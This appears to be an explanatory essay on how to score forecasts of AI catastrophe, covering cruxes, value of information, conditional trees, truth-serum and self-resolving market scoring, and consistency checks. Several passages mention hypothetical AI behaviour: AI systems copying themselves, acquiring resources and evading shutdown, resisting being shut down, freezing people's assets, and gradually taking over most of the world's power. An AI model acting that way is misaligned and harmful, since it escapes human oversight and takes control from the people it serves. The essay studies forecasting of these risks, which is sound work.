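Survivors might not agree on whether a catastrophe had happened. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration includes a collapse that lasts a million years. AI would count as the cause only if more than 80% of a panel of researchers employed by the project's funder in 2023 agreed, and few of them will be alive in 2100. A reader called Ryan, commenting on the institute's summary, estimates that the definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe they expect from an AI takeover. In one of Ryan's scenarios, AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully and gradually acquire most of the world's power and resources without killing large numbers of people. The economy booms, so the question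 would resolve "no", even though humanity has lost control of its future. The institute replied that it had struggled to write satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia.

Researchers have therefore looked for things they can score sooner.

### Nearer questions that would change people's minds

A good crux has a reasonable chance of going either way, and its answer would change a person's long-range forecast by a lot. Value of information combines the two. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, it is

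VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U)),

where

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

This is how much a forecaster expects their logarithmic score on U to improve once they know the answer to C.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the full report on the 2023 collaboration, gives the example of Alice, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she would raise her forecast to 28%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 15.7%. For her, the value of information from the 2030 question is 0.0104. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.500, so the 2030 question provides about 2.1% of the maximum.

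That seemingly low figure is similar to those for the best cruxes the concerned group found. Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas. Participants then spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and an hour forecasting each of four. The table gives each group's median probability of a "yes" answer and the median value of the question as a share of the maximum.

| Question for 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Value (concerned) | Value (sceptics) |
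|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
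| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Each group's best question was whether people like them would change their minds. Apart from that, the concerned participants mostly wanted to know about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics mostly wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power.

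A crux can be informative to both sides without bringing them closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic measure of disagreement between two people, equal to the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log-odds. The METR question did best on this measure and should reduce disagreement by 5.35% on average for the median pair of opponents.

That pair, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, started at 0.20% and 22.9%. If METR finds the dangerous abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap. If it doesn't, Blake would stay at about 0.20% and Yael would fall to 19.4%. Their combined estimate of the chance of the finding is 22%, so the expected gap is 21.7 percentage points, down from 22.7. The gap is expected to shrink because METR probably won't find the abilities and Yael would then worry less, not because the two would meet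 in the middle.

Other cruxes should push the camps apart. The question about the five researchers had the largest such effect, increasing the middle pair's disagreement by about 10%. If the researchers don't halve their estimates, a worried person who had hoped they would becomes more worried, while the most confident sceptics don't change their estimates.

### The cruxes that have come due

One of the 33 questions was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or an open Millennium Prize problem by 2030. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 already meets this condition, though the rules leave the formal decision to a panel. The sceptics did better on this question because they had given the event twice the concerned group's probability.

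According to the participants' answers, the proof should barely change anyone's forecast of catastrophe. The median sceptic had said 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The median concerned participant had said 20% if AI solved one and 23.75% if it didn't, so the proof should make them slightly less worried. People who cite the proof as a reason for the two camps to converge are assuming that it bears on the risk of catastrophe more than either camp thought.

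Another question was whether AI would forecast better in 2030 than the median of ten superforecasters. The answer will probably be "yes", because AI systems had statistically matched superforecasters on ForecastBench by July 2026. Most of the other questions can't resolve "no" until 2030. Christiano, one of the five named researchers, seems unlikely to halve his long-run estimate, because his estimate of the risk over the next year rose in autumn 2026.

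When the METR question resolves, the forecasts on it can be scored against the outcome. The concerned group considered a positive finding 25 times as likely as the sceptics did, so such a finding would strongly favour the concerned group's view of how AI is developing. If there is no such finding, the result would favour the sceptics by only 1.3 to 1. Either way, the score would apply only to this crux, not to forecasts of catastrophe.

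The wording of a question matters too. Both camps thought it was important to know whether AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and resist shutdown, yet two questions about this had no value to the median person in either group. One participant explained that four published demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another that the answer would depend entirely on who judged them. Two people can also imagine different events that would count as a "yes". If the question is whether AI will resist being shut down, a pessimist may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic imagines a minor laboratory result that only technically meets the criteria.

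The rankings are also uncertain, with only eleven people on each side. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants, the order of most of the sceptics' lower-ranked questions was largely noise. They didn't ask how people would respond if several cruxes came true together, so nobody can add up the separate effects.

### Conditional trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find better cruxes. They asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that person's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. For an event further along a branch, the 10% threshold applied to its chance of happening if the earlier events on the branch had occurred.

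The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions with ten popular ones from two forecasting platforms. The interview questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). For questions due between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference between the interview and platform questions wasn't statistically significant.

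The best question due by 2030 was about "administrative disempowerment". It would resolve "yes" if, for example, AI systems froze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or kept at least 5% of adults from taking part in a national election. It provided 3.55% of the maximum value, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

The comparison favours the interviews, because people on forecasting platforms usually choose questions because they find them interesting, not because the answers would help estimate the risk of extinction. Eight forecasters is also a small sample, and even the best 2030 question would reduce their uncertainty by less than 4%. The method takes a lot of work, though McCaslin and colleagues suggest that shorter interviews, crowdsourcing or language models could reduce it.

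They also propose returning to the forecasters as the questions resolve, to see whether they update as they said they would.

### Separating progress from harm

Two people may give different probabilities because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what it will do once it has improved. Researchers can separate these causes by asking for forecasts under several fixed scenarios of AI progress.

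Suppose Ann gives rapid AI progress a 30% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if progress is rapid and 4% if it isn't. Her overall forecast is 8.8%. Ben gives rapid progress a 10% chance and puts the risk at 2% if it happens and 0.4% if it doesn't, so his overall forecast is 0.56%. Ben's forecast would rise to 0.88% if he adopted only Ann's view of progress, and to 5.6% if he adopted only her view of the danger. They mostly disagree about the danger, so evidence of rapid progress would do little to settle their argument.

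Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used this approach with economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The researchers described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks. Participants gave the probability of each scenario, then forecast the economy overall and assuming the scenarios occurred.

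The researchers split the total variance of the forecasts into four parts to test Cunningham's (2025) claim that disagreements about AI's economic effects are really about AI, not economics. These are the results for economists and AI experts together.

| Source of variance | GDP growth in 2050 | Share of adults in the labour force in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty within a scenario | 69.1% | 44.7% |
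| Disagreement between people about the same scenario | 26.3% | 51.5% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.4% |

About 99% of the disagreement between people was about what would happen within a scenario. This contradicts Cunningham's claim, though people did disagree about how likely rapid progress was. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. The median economist expected GDP to grow by 3.5% a year in 2050 if progress was rapid and 2.5% overall, so raising the probability of the rapid scenario from 6.7% to 20% changes expected growth by only about 0.13 percentage points.

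The result might not hold for forecasts of catastrophe. In the 2026 expert panel, the median risk by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, so the chance of each scenario could matter more. The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030. If two economists agree about 2030 but expect different progress over the following twenty years, the calculation counts that difference as disagreement about economics.

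On several questions, more than a tenth of the economists also made inconsistent forecasts. They gave the rapid scenario so much weight, or so wide a range of outcomes, that no forecast for the other scenarios could produce their overall forecast.

By 2030 researchers can score the probabilities that people gave to the scenarios, but they can never score forecasts conditional on a scenario that doesn't happen. If progress turns out to be slow, they won't be able to test Ann's 20% or Ben's 2%, however long humanity survives.

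### Paying people to predict one another

When researchers can't compare a forecast with the outcome, they can compare it with other people's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, two groups answer the same question without communicating, and each person earns more the closer they come to the other group's median. Since neither group can see the other's answers, a sensible strategy is to work out what careful people would conclude from the evidence. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions with known answers and found that the forecasts were about as accurate as those made under ordinary scoring.

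The weakness appears when someone knows more than the other group. Suppose a researcher has seen alarming test results and believes the risk is 10%, but expects the other group's median to be 1%. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median and the researcher's expectation is right, reporting 10% would bring a penalty of 0.0081 and reporting 1% would bring none, so the scoring rewards the researcher for hiding the information that others most need.

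The institute's 2022 tournament rewarded long-range forecasts in a similar way. When people are rewarded for matching others, they have a reason to move their forecasts closer together even if their beliefs stay the same. To measure whether beliefs are converging, researchers should therefore also ask for each person's own probability, privately and without a reward for matching.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), is designed to avoid rewarding people for agreeing with the majority. People answer a question and also predict how many others will give each answer. Someone who gives answer k receives

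ln(xₖ/yₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(zⱼ/xⱼ),

where x is the actual share giving an answer, y is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and z is the person's own prediction. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions.

For example, suppose the question is whether the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 exceeds 5%, and 40% of people say yes. Those people predict that 35% will say yes, and everyone else predicts 20%. The geometric mean of the predictions is 25%, so "yes" is more common than predicted and scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. "No" is less common than predicted and scores −0.20, so the minority who said yes score higher.

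Honest answers tend to score well because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will usually expect that view to be more common than the rest of the group does. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest, but the proof assumes a large group with a common prior, and people who disagree about AI risk almost certainly don't share one. An honest opinion also isn't necessarily accurate. If a frightening film persuades 40% of people that the risk is high when everyone expected 25%, the scoring rewards those it persuaded, whatever the true risk.

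*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes scoring forecasts against a later forecast instead of the outcome. People forecast one at a time after seeing the earlier forecasts, and the market has a fixed chance of closing after each forecast. When it closes, the last forecast is treated as the correct answer, and most of the earlier forecasters are paid according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs.

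If the last forecast is r, a forecast of x receives

r ln(x) + (1−r) ln(1−x).

Someone who moves their forecast from 5% to 10% gains 0.036 if the last forecast is 12%, and loses 0.017 if it is 5%. A rational forecaster who believes the probability is p expects the better-informed last forecast to equal p on average (the martingale property). They should therefore report p, because the average score for any report depends only on the average last forecast.

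This works in theory because the last forecaster has seen everyone else's reports and also has their own information. It fails if the last forecaster misreads the evidence. Suppose a group has settled on 1% because of a mistake in a well-known report, and an expert who has found the mistake moves the forecast to 10%. If the next person doesn't understand the correction and ends the market at 1%, the expert loses 0.071. An expert who expects this would do better not to correct the mistake.

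None of these methods can distinguish a shared insight from a shared error. They are most useful when people have different evidence but agree on how to interpret it, whereas people in the AI-risk dispute have much the same evidence and disagree about what it means.

### Letting a panel decide

Some events will be visible when they happen, but people will argue about what to call them. Intersubjective resolution settles such questions by a group's later judgement. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median probability was 80%, and the median date, assuming it happens, was 2050.

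In its heading, the institute reports that most experts expect "AGI" before 2100, but it doesn't mention that this depends on the panel's later agreement. The omission matters if the panel might be slow to recognise AGI, reluctant to admit it, or too easily impressed. A quick reader could also mistake 2050 for the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. That date assumes the panel eventually agrees, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%.

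In 2025, the critic titotal explained a more serious error with a question of this kind. Panel members had predicted what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios describing AI progress at the end of 2030. People then reported each predicted share as the probability that the scenario would happen.

These can be very different numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, they expect 80% of the panel to choose the rapid description. If it doesn't, they expect 15% to choose it anyway, because the descriptions are open to interpretation. The predicted share is

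0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%.

A reader who mistakes this share for a probability will think the forecaster's probability of rapid progress is more than twice what it is. The same mistake can also make the probability look too low, since someone certain of rapid progress might predict a share of only 80%.

Who is on the panel also affects the answer. In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned team would choose the experts who decide whether somebody had found a theoretical solution to making AI safe. If those experts said yes, the median concerned participant's probability would drop to 2%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics may not trust those experts. For a question about US regulation, the institute planned a fairer panel, with each side recommending the same number of forecasters.

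A panel's vote can settle whether AGI exists in the ordinary sense of the word, but a panel voting in 2050 on whether AI will cause a catastrophe in 2090 can only give another forecast.

### Forecasting future forecasts

Researchers can also ask forecasters to predict what people will believe at a later date, a question that can be resolved once the next survey is done. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a market on whether the median estimate in the next survey of AI researchers will exceed 5%. In May 2026 the price was 69%.

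A trader disputed even this question, arguing that the 2023 survey had already settled it because the description mentioned only the 2022 survey and the 2023 median was still exactly 5%. The market's creator decided to wait for the 2024 results. The trader also pointed out that another version of the survey question, about humans losing control of AI, had a median of 10%. Using that version would have made "yes" almost certain.

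The price is also a poor measure of how much opinion will change, because the median would pass 5% if just over half of the researchers answered 6%.

Forecasting one's own future forecast is more useful. One sceptic in the 2023 collaboration put the risk at 0.000001%. During a call, they guessed there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and said any change would almost certainly be upward. They then realised that their present forecast must be too low, and raised it tenfold. They had noticed a violation of the martingale property and corrected it without new evidence about AI.

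The same reasoning applies roughly to groups. In 2022, the median superforecaster gave extinction by 2100 a 0.38% chance. A rational person with that forecast can give at most a 7.6% chance that their own forecast will ever reach 5%, because 0.38% is 7.6% of 5%. The sceptics gave a 5% chance that the median superforecaster would reach 5% by 2030, which is just within the limit. The concerned group gave a 30% chance, which implies that they thought the superforecasters' estimate was too low and expected it to rise.

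Forecasts of people's future opinions are least reliable when those people treat one another's opinions as evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants put so much weight on their peers' future views because a change of mind among trusted colleagues would probably mean that surprising new information had come out. But if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, no one will, and if a few people change theirs for a bad reason, the rest may follow.

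### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Some forecasts are certain to score worse than an alternative. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance by 2050 and a 6% chance by 2100. These forecasts are inconsistent, because a catastrophe by 2050 is also a catastrophe by 2100. Changing both numbers to 8% lowers their combined Brier penalty whether the catastrophe happens by 2050, between 2050 and 2100, or not at all by 2100.

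| What happens | Penalty for 10% and 6% | Penalty for 8% and 8% |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe by 2100 | 0.0136 | 0.0128 |
| Catastrophe between 2050 and 2100 | 0.8936 | 0.8528 |
| Catastrophe before 2050 | 1.6936 | 1.6928 |

We can therefore say today that the original pair is worse, without knowing anything about AI.

The same check works when one event includes another. The probability that AI kills everyone can't exceed the probability that it kills more than 60% of people, which in turn can't exceed the probability that it kills more than 10%. Conditional forecasts also have to be consistent with the overall forecast. Suppose a person puts catastrophe at 20% overall, but gives a crux a 40% chance of coming true and says catastrophe would be 80% likely if it did. Those last two numbers imply at least a 32% chance of catastrophe, so for the total to be 20%, the probability of catastrophe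 if the crux didn't come true would have to be −20%.

Researchers should check each person's forecasts for consistency, because a group's medians can be inconsistent even when every member's forecasts are consistent. In 2023, participants gave the chance that a very bad outcome from AI would occur before 2100, between 2100 and 2200, between 2200 and 3023, or not at all. If the answers refer to the first such outcome, each person's should add up to 100%. The sceptics' medians were 7.6%, 12%, 20% and 70%, which add up to 109.6%.

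A failed consistency check shows that there is a mistake but not where it is. Another sceptic multiplied the probabilities they gave to each step in Carlsmith's list of steps toward catastrophe, and got about a hundredth of the 0.2% they had forecast directly. They had been aiming high, partly because they disliked forecasting anything close to zero, so they lowered their forecast to 0.1%, which was still about fifty times the product. Either the direct forecast was too high or the steps left out some routes to catastrophe.
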